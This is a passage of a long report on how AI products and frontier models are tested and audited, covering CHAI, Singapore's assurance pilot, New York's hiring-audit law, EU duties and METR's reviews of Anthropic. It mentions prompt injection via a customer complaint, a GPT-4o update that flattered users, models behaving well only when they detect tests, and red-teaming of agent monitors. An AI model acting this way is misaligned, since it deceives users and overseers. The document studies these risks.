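By then CHAI had given up on the national network. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the idea collapsed early in 2025. CHAI announced no change until June, however, and that month Anderson was still telling members that the laboratories were "not dead". Anderson later called the plan a misstep. CHAI had assumed that hospitals wanted models tested before they bought them, but hospitals were more worried about monitoring the models they already had. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals told Anderson that it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee only a handful of models.

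CHAI instead began recommending companies that sell monitoring and management software. Hospitals may have asked for this, but a company that helps a hospital keep track of its models is not an independent tester of them. In February 2026, one of the companies said CHAI had asked its partners to stop calling themselves certified.

The federal government supported the laboratories under President Biden but opposed CHAI under President Trump. In October 2025 two senior health officials wrote that they would not let CHAI or any similar group act as an unofficial regulator, or make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition soon afterwards. CHAI had dropped the laboratories months before the government's opposition, which makes a revival with federal money unlikely for now.

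Several smaller schemes have taken up parts of the work. The American Heart Association is developing a laboratory with the company Dandelion Health to validate models that predict heart disease and related conditions, which is close to the original idea. Other schemes certify organisations. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, has designed a new AI certification for both large health systems and small rural clinics, according to *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026). URAC, another accreditor, gave its first health AI accreditations to three companies in August, according to *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026).

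These certificates mainly cover governance, meaning how an organisation chooses, supervises and withdraws its AI tools. Like the European checks on PIP's procedures, they reveal little about the product itself. One would have helped Michigan's patients only if it had led the hospital to run the test its researchers ran and act on the result.

CHAI now looks to the states for evidence. Several are setting up sandboxes, which are schemes for trying out health AI while federal rules remain unsettled. Anderson told Hughes (2026), in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, that the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that the tools work.

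## Firms that build products on other companies' models

Epic both developed and integrated its sepsis model, so a hospital with a complaint had one company to call. Generative AI products often have at least two makers, because the integrator buys access to a model that an AI laboratory trained.

### What an integrator adds

Suppose a software firm builds a customer service assistant for an online shop. The firm writes instructions for another company's model to be polite and discuss only orders and returns. It connects the model to the shop's policies and customer records, so that software can find relevant passages and give them to the model before it answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The firm gives the assistant tools, such as a function that issues refunds, and sets permissions, such as a limit of $100 per refund. It also adds filters that block certain questions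 and answers.

These additions can turn a safe model into an unsafe product. The model had no customer addresses to leak in the laboratory's tests, but in the shop it may have access to thousands, and a badly designed search could give it the wrong customer's record. An out-of-date returns policy will produce wrong answers however good the model is. A customer might also write a complaint that contains a hidden instruction to pay a refund, an attack called prompt injection. An assistant that can only write may just give a silly reply, but one that can issue refunds may give away the shop's money.

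Conversely, a model that sometimes invents facts may be quite safe in a product that uses it only to sort messages into six queues, because the software can discard any output that doesn't name one of the six. The $100 limit caps the loss on each refund even if someone tricks the model. The purpose matters too. Kalkar and colleagues point out that one firm may use a model to draft emails and another may use the same model to screen job applicants, and that perhaps only the screening needs an independent assessment.

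### What an integrator cannot see

The software firm usually doesn't know exactly what data the laboratory used for training. If the firm takes its test questions from public sources, the training data may have included them, and a high score may partly reflect memorization. The firm also sees only the test results the laboratory chooses to share. If the laboratory has found that the model's safeguards weaken in long conversations but hasn't shared this, the firm may have to discover it independently. Kalkar and colleagues say that companies adopting AI rarely have the information they need from developers to test it in their own setting.

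The laboratory can also change the model after the firm has tested it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days because it made the model flatter users. A product that switched to such an update automatically could pass its tests one week and behave differently the next. Laboratories often let customers stay on a fixed version, but eventually retire it.

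The firm can look for changes by repeating its tests, but small tests are not very sensitive. Suppose the assistant gives wrong answers to 4% of questions, so the firm expects eight errors in a test of 200. Even if nothing has changed, it will see 12 or more errors about one time in ten. The firm will waste a lot of time if it investigates every such rise, but it may miss a real change if it ignores them.

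### Seventeen products in Singapore

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's technology regulator, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot to find out how outsiders could test finished products. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI products with 16 specialist testing firms (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). About half of the 33 participants came from Singapore. Sixteen of the products were already in use, but seven of these were in use only as a trial version or by selected users.

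AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) describes how the accounting firm PwC tested a tool submitted by the bank Standard Chartered. The tool drafts emails to wealthy clients based on their financial details and the bank's views on the markets. The bank gave PwC the tool's instructions and an initial set of 20 invented clients. PwC turned the instructions into a checklist (for example, an email must not promise returns) and had another language model mark each draft against it. Human experts also marked some of the drafts to check the automated marking. This method can show whether the tool follows the bank's instructions, but not whether the instructions are right.

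PwC spent about 520 hours on the work and the bank about 100, while the language models cost only a few hundred dollars. They also needed considerable time for risk reviews and contracts before starting. The two companies published the method but kept the findings confidential.

Changi General Hospital submitted for testing a tool that reads reports on bowel examinations and recommends when each patient should return for another. The hospital had built it on a government platform that used a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's Claude, so it was two organisations removed from the model's training data. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the consulting firm SoftServe checked eight facts that the tool extracted, such as the number of growths, as well as its final recommendation.

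SoftServe found that the tool sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, because several different findings can lead to the same advice. A test of the recommendations alone would have missed those mistakes, even though the same mistakes could lead to the wrong advice for other patients. The test used only about 100 reports, so even a perfect score would have left some doubt. A tool that makes a mistake in 3% of reports has about a 5% chance of making none in 100.

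Changi Airport had two firms test AskMax, a chatbot for travellers. PRISM Eval sent it thousands of automated attacks in six areas of harmful content and compared its replies with those of base models, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025). Guardrails AI simulated ordinary travellers and measured, among other things, how often the chatbot refused questions it should have answered. A chatbot that refused every question would do very well in PRISM Eval's test but would not help travellers.

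Participants in 13 of the 17 cases had trouble finding or making suitable test data. Standard sets of test questions were of little help for products that answered from a company's own documents, and most testers managed only a few hundred test cases. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours in total. Testers also needed more time from doctors, bankers and other experts than people tend to expect.

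The pilot provides good evidence about the work product testing involves, but almost no evidence about whether the products were safe. The participants volunteered, each chose which risks mattered, and some picked their own tester. The organisers did not ask to see the results.

The pilot's organisers in Singapore have since drafted voluntary guidelines on four risks, which AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists as invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to attack. They also opened a permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Fourtitude, which makes customer service chatbots for Malaysian clients, used the sandbox to test for religious, racial and royal sensitivities as well as the usual risks. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* (2025) concludes from that work that a firm cannot simply copy its filters from one product to another.

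### New York's audits of hiring tools

One participant in the Singapore pilot, the Taiwanese start-up Mind Interview, sells a tool that screens job candidates. Its tester checked the tool for bias using invented candidates of different sexes and races, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025). Mind Interview volunteered for this test, but New York City has required a similar one since July 2023.

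New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers that use an automated tool to make hiring or promotion decisions to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

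The duty falls on the employer that deploys the tool, although another company usually makes it. A city can regulate employers within its borders more easily than software companies elsewhere. But *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) notes that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the maker's training data or the tool's workings.

Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits on the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some may not have used such a tool, may have notified candidates by email, or may have decided that the law did not cover them.

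The city's definition makes that decision easy. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers buy the same tool. One interviews the candidates with the highest scores, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score the same weight as a manager's opinion, so it doesn't need one, even if its managers nearly always agree with the score. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a score.

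An employer also has a financial reason not to publish an audit. Fines can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit might help the plaintiffs.

### What the published audits measured

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*, 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found nearly all ratios above 0.8 in a smaller collection, and they suggest that the high ratios may be explained by employers' freedom to opt out. The two results are compatible because one report can contain dozens of ratios.

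Many audits contained little information about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others appeared to share results. Some audits used invented data because real data were scarce. A few auditors generated candidates' scores at random, so their audits could not detect bias in the tool. One auditor used the word "passed" in its reports, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which it had failed a tool.

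The prescribed measure can also miss bias in the way an employer uses a tool. If the tool produces scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. But an employer may interview only the highest scorers. In this invented example, the audit would show no difference between men and women:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
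| Scored above the median | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| Invited to an interview | 130 | 70 | 0.54 |

Missing data add more uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the true ratio would be 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8 under this extreme assumption, compared with 28% if applicants with missing data had the same mix of sexes and races as the others.

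The maker of a tool can also test it. According to Eightfold's *Responsible AI*, BABL AI audited the company's hiring software in June 2026, but Eightfold ran the tests. An auditor can usefully check a maker's work, as the FDA does with drug trials. But according to the same page, customers can change the job descriptions, questionnaires and scoring criteria, all of which affect the output. An employer that changes them may get different results from those in the audit.

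### Weak enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but the city's hotline misdirected 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made about hiring tools.

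The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 it had a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner with a record of tough enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Better enforcement would catch employers that ignore the law but do little about those that keep their tools outside the law's definition.

From October 2027, Connecticut will take a lighter approach, requiring employers to tell people about automated hiring tools but not to have the tools audited (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Courts may consider evidence of bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, so an employer that expects to be sued has some reason to test anyway.

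### What developers must tell integrators in Europe

New York's law gives employers a duty but no right to the information they need to meet it. Article 53 of the EU AI Act is meant to fill part of this gap. It requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to firms that intend to build the model into their own systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must help those firms understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own legal duties.

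The Act's minimum list includes the model's intended tasks, the rules for acceptable use, and the type and origin of the training data, but not the developer's test results. Developers of the most powerful models must record those results, and the EU's AI Office, a regulator, can ask to see them. Article 53 also lets developers protect trade secrets, so an integrator may have to guess at faults the developer has already found.

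The Act places its heaviest duties on the "provider" of a high-risk system, and hiring tools are generally high-risk. A firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model and sells it under its own name is the provider. Under Article 25, a firm also becomes the provider if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could take on a provider's duties.

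The original provider must then supply the information and technical access that the new provider needs, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A company should not have to support a use it has forbidden, but this exception also lets a developer avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its terms. Article 25 separately requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on what information and access the supplier will provide, but a small integrator may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

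### Should integrators be responsible?

An integrator knows its product's purpose and can also change the instructions, remove a tool or tighten a permission the same day. A laboratory that trains models cannot test thousands of products it has never seen. SoftServe found the hidden errors in the Singapore hospital's tool because the hospital changed its own instructions to make the tool list the eight facts separately. The laboratory that trained the model had neither the patients' reports nor the specialists' answers.

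Many integrators would struggle to test their products well. Kim and colleagues say that many organisations developing or deploying AI lack the capacity to design their own assessment process. Standard Chartered could afford to have five people at PwC test an email tool, but a start-up with ten employees probably could not. The start-up would also find it hard to persuade a large AI laboratory to share its test results or delay a change to a model. Cunningham and Witt advise employers to demand contracts that require suppliers to give notice of changes and help with audits, but a supplier is more likely to accept such terms from a customer it is afraid to lose.

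These are reasons to help integrators, but not to excuse them. A firm that cannot tell whether its hiring tool is biased should not sell it, even if testing is difficult. The best division of responsibility is probably for integrators to answer for the finished product, developers to disclose known faults and give notice of changes, and employers and other deployers to answer for the settings they choose. New York's experience suggests that the law should also define the covered products by what they do, since a firm can easily redescribe how much it relies on a score.

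### Certificates for AI agents

A small integrator that cannot test its own product may prefer to buy a certificate. Private companies have begun to offer them for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks, such as issuing refunds, with little supervision. In 2025 an American start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, introduced AIUC-1, a standard for agents, alongside insurance against their failures.

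Like Europe's notified bodies, companies that sell certificates have a commercial reason to be lenient. The insurance may partly correct this, because an insurer that approves a dangerous agent may have to pay for the damage. But that works only if the company that sets the standard bears some of the loss, and only for harms that lead to claims. A job applicant whom an agent unfairly rejects, for example, may never find out and so never make a claim.

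Singapore instead announced an AI Tester Accreditation Programme in 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Participants in the pilot had asked for such a scheme, and the testing firms among them stand to gain from it. Accreditation could help a small firm find a competent tester, but the firm would still need a new test whenever it gave its agent another tool.

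## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's outside reviews

A firm that builds on another company's model gets much of what it knows about that model from the developer. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, publish long documents about the dangers of their systems and write most of these documents themselves. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR examine the evidence behind part of one such document. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. It agreed with Anthropic that the danger was low, but thought the company might already have crossed a warning threshold it had set for itself.

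### How Anthropic assesses its own models

Developers start testing a model during training. They save unfinished versions, called checkpoints, and score them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Computers can run and mark most benchmarks. Other tests, such as uplift studies, need people. Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a dangerous task when they use the model.

A company may use a new model internally before releasing it to the public. METR argued in January 2025 that this makes testing before release insufficient. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review before internal use, sandboxes that restrict what a model can access, and automated monitoring of the model's work.

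When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card with the model's test results. A risk report is broader, because it covers the company's models over several months, including unreleased ones. Anthropic judges the dangers under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a voluntary framework. It can change the policy and issued three new versions between 29 April and 8 July 2026, though it publishes each version with the changes marked. A drug company has less freedom, because it files its measure of success with the FDA before the trial starts.

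The August report has a chapter on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic divides its argument into eight claims. It first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, and that the misalignment it already knows about should do little harm. It then argues that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects everything a model does is very unlikely. This claim rests partly on experience with earlier models and partly on how Anthropic trained the current ones. Further claims concern the safeguards that would limit the damage if Anthropic were wrong. An outsider who can only send questions to Claude cannot check most of this argument.

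Anthropic also lists weaknesses in its argument. One is evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognizes when it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would look safer than it is. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this adds little, since nobody could rely on a badly misaligned model to judge the argument fairly.

A company that wants to release a model may also run out of time to test it. On an online forum, Mahajan criticised the section on chemical and biological risks in the system card for Claude Opus 5. The model matched or beat another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, on nearly every automated benchmark, and Anthropic did not have time to run the slower tests with people. It still judged Opus 5 to be probably less dangerous than Mythos 5, based mostly on general impressions and on one long biological task given to an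 early checkpoint. Mahajan agreed with the conclusion but not with the reasoning.

### The case for self-assessment

Anthropic's staff can run a new model as often as they like, compare it with earlier versions and ask the people who trained it what they changed. Outside reviewers have much less access. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before Anthropic released it in September 2026. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic: results from the company's own tests on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

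The companies that build frontier models employ many of the people who best understand how those models can fail. A developer that finds a fault during training can also change the training.

Developers sometimes report their own failures, too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. But Anthropic did not notice the gap during that time, which is an argument for outside review.

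The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessment should add to developers' own work, not replace it. That view suits its members, who would be assessed, but hardly anyone proposes to abolish internal testing. The disagreement is over whether the company should also make the final judgment about what its tests mean.

Anthropic has a lot of money at stake when it judges whether using AI to build better AI has become dangerous. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's reading of the prospectus for the company's share sale, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI in this way, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

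### The first disagreement, over the February report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of employees about how they used the model. METR (2026) reviewed this section of the report in May and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion.

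METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, offered too few possible answers and framed its questions badly. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Small surveys leave a lot of room for error. If Anthropic had asked 15 randomly chosen employees whether the model could do their job, and all of them had said no, the share of all staff who would say yes could still be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level.

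METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic had therefore reached the right conclusion for poor reasons, and the same method might give the wrong answer for a more capable model.

METR further objected that Anthropic's argument mostly considered whether AI could take over research completely, although AI might greatly speed up research before then. This objection became more important later. METR also recommended that Anthropic report leading indicators, which are measurements that give early warning of progress.

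### The August report and the factor of two

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers February to July. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its models had reached the top of its best tests. Those tests can no longer show whether a new model is slightly or vastly better than the last one.

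Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems. If models help to build their successors, each generation may arrive sooner, leaving people outside the company less time to find out what is happening.

Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for this danger. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, summarizes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). By her summary, the threshold is met when two conditions hold. Anthropic observes or expects that AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It is also plausible that the cause is AI rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

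In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

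The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's best estimate, so an auditor who only checked one against the other would have found nothing wrong. But readers could not tell from "less than two" how close the company thought it was to the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

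In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by that date.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published a larger study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours, or twice the time PwC spent testing one bank's email tool in Singapore.

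METR called its access unprecedented. In a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it lists figures on several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. METR therefore analysed Anthropic's measurements but did not repeat them, whereas engineers in Gujarat went back to the factories and measured the pollution again.

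METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks so that researchers can compare models of different ages. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. If it had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, the acceleration would be 1.9. The estimates vary a good deal:

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
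|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same analysis with other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was fairly slow before late 2025, which could also exaggerate the later speed-up. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it leaves out most of these problems.

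Every range in the table includes the threshold of two, so the benchmarks cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR also based its overall judgement on other evidence, and the team was not unanimous.

The latest unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. The internal models' scores make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, when the first Mythos model appeared, and then continued at the old rate. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that. Outsiders could not have learned the internal models' scores by testing the products on sale.

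### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. METR said this was a guess. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause.

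If METR's guess is right, the overall pace of progress has doubled, but AI alone did not double it. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, and AI would have multiplied that by about 1.7. Anthropic's August statement concerned how much AI had sped up its research, while METR's estimate concerned overall progress, so the two differ a little less than they appear to. On Cotra's reading of the policy, though, the overall pace is what matters, as long as AI is plausibly the cause.

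In informal polls in October, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer may set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day, but still has to wait for the computers to run it, and the result may be useless. One researcher did say that people now tried far more ideas, each of which had once taken a day or two to write.

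METR works on the dangers of AI and might have an interest in alarming results. But Mowshowitz says that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, the finding is less likely to reflect what the team hoped to find.

### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reported that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz points out that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from speeding up further. That is unfortunate, because readers who want to know what will happen next need that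 analysis most.

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, admitted the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR did not endorse the company's reasoning, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

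Anthropic's reason for the redactions is partly convincing. A detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help rivals, and anyone worried about the pace of AI should not want them to have it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell which ones serve which purpose.

Evidence can be checked without being published. Drug companies also leave some trials unpublished, but the FDA sees them and runs its own analysis of the data. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to see METR's full report. A second group of experts could then at least examine how METR reached its conclusions. A second opinion would be useful because METR's team had trouble interpreting the redacted evidence, much of which had several plausible explanations.

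### Anthropic's statement of 10 November

Early in November, Anthropic amended its prospectus to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus again to say that it had met the threshold. The company's stated grounds, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), were "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not what it had observed from current models.

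Anthropic's system card for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated the day before. In it, the company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since the system card concerned one model and the prospectus concerned the direction of the company's research. The policy covers progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, so the company could meet the threshold without saying that any existing model had.

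Anthropic therefore moved towards METR's view without fully accepting it. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly been past the threshold since July, whereas Anthropic dated its decision to November and based it mainly on expectations about the future. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

It is hard to tell whether METR's work caused the change. Anthropic could read METR's findings before publication, because it had to decide what to redact, so the first amendment may already have been a response to them. But it also had newer models and more recent data than in August. American investors can also sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, which gave Anthropic's lawyers a reason to be more careful there than in a voluntary report.

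### Who could overrule whom

METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions. Anthropic decided which requests for data to grant and which evidence METR could publish. METR could not require Anthropic to correct its August report, to declare that it had met the threshold or to delay a model.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, is another possible check. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust with the employees' support. He also thinks it looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. An outside evaluator therefore could not count on the Trust to enforce a warning that Anthropic's leaders had rejected.

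METR's one effective power was to publish its disagreement. This power would probably have had little effect if Anthropic could have blocked the report, as it could with another METR review two weeks earlier.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which help classify METR's study. At level 1, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and takes much of the company's information on trust. Level 2 requires deeper access to non-public information and a wider look at the company, so fewer conclusions depend on the company's word. At level 3, the auditor would confirm the important facts independently. Level 4 adds continuous checking to rule out deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced ones.

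METR's November study fits best between levels 1 and 2. METR had far more access to internal data, forecasts and staff than in a normal test before release. But the study answered one question at one point in time, and Anthropic supplied the figures. If Anthropic had left out an unreleased model or changed some scores, METR might have noticed an inconsistency in the interviews, but it had no reliable way to find out. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but PIP's auditors also worked from PIP's own records, which PIP had altered.

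An auditor who could run the unreleased models and take data directly from the company's systems would get closer to level 3. That would cost more and create new risks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but an evaluator with a frontier developer's secrets would be a much more attractive target.

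### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each committed to embedding outside evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic also signed a White House accord on working with outside auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face.

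Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators who have expertise in frontier models and are independent, meaning they hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has set conditions on payment, editorial control and disclosure for outside reviews. METR's work in 2026 shows why all three matter.

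Anthropic did not pay METR for the test of Mythos 5.1 or for the November study. METR does not appear to need the money, since it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell the use of their models, and METR used most of them to analyse data. METR says other large AI companies have also given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that disliked METR's findings could make its work much harder by withdrawing access. Kalkar and colleagues propose a rule against selling advice to a company one assesses. That rule would matter more for Accenture, a consulting firm, than for METR.

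The terms on editing changed from one piece of work to the next:

| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | What Anthropic could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1 (September) | Anthropic's benchmark scores and answers, plus ten business days with the model | Review and edit it | METR approved the final version |
| Review of the August report's chapter on misalignment (October) | The internal version of the report | Redact it or forbid publication | No redactions |
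| Study of faster research (November) | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information | METR published its conclusions without most of the key evidence |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. They had agreed to it before Anthropic announced its new arrangements, and they expected different terms in future. After comments from Anthropic, they clarified some wording and slightly improved their method, but they did not change their conclusions. Anthropic removed nothing from this review, the text over which it had the most power, but it removed a great deal from the November study, where its right to redact was narrower. This is probably because METR had seen far more secrets by then, so deeper access can make an evaluator better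 informed but its public report less informative.

Disclosure partly makes up for this. A reader who knows that Anthropic could have forbidden a review will treat a favourable one with more caution. METR now puts a statement about redactions at the top of its reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, states that METR noted every redaction important to its conclusions. Companies can still withhold information from an evaluator, which a statement about redactions will not reveal.

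### Do companies change anything in response?

The clearest documented response is a change of wording. After criticising the February report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and it published both its original review and one that accounted for the planned changes. It recommended the original so that readers could see what the report had said before the criticism. This was sensible, because a company that quietly corrects its report can make the outside review look unfair or unnecessary.

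Anthropic may also have improved its evidence. METR asked in May for more leading indicators, and by August the private report contained figures that let METR calculate one. Anthropic might have collected those figures anyway, since it needed to know how close it was to its own threshold.

Evaluators have also looked for faults that a developer can repair. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had also found new weaknesses in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. A developer can fix such weaknesses and ask the same people to attack the system again. The right response is less clear when an evaluator finds that a developer's research is going twice as fast as before,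 because the remedy might be to slow down.

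## Government institutes as testers in Britain and the United States

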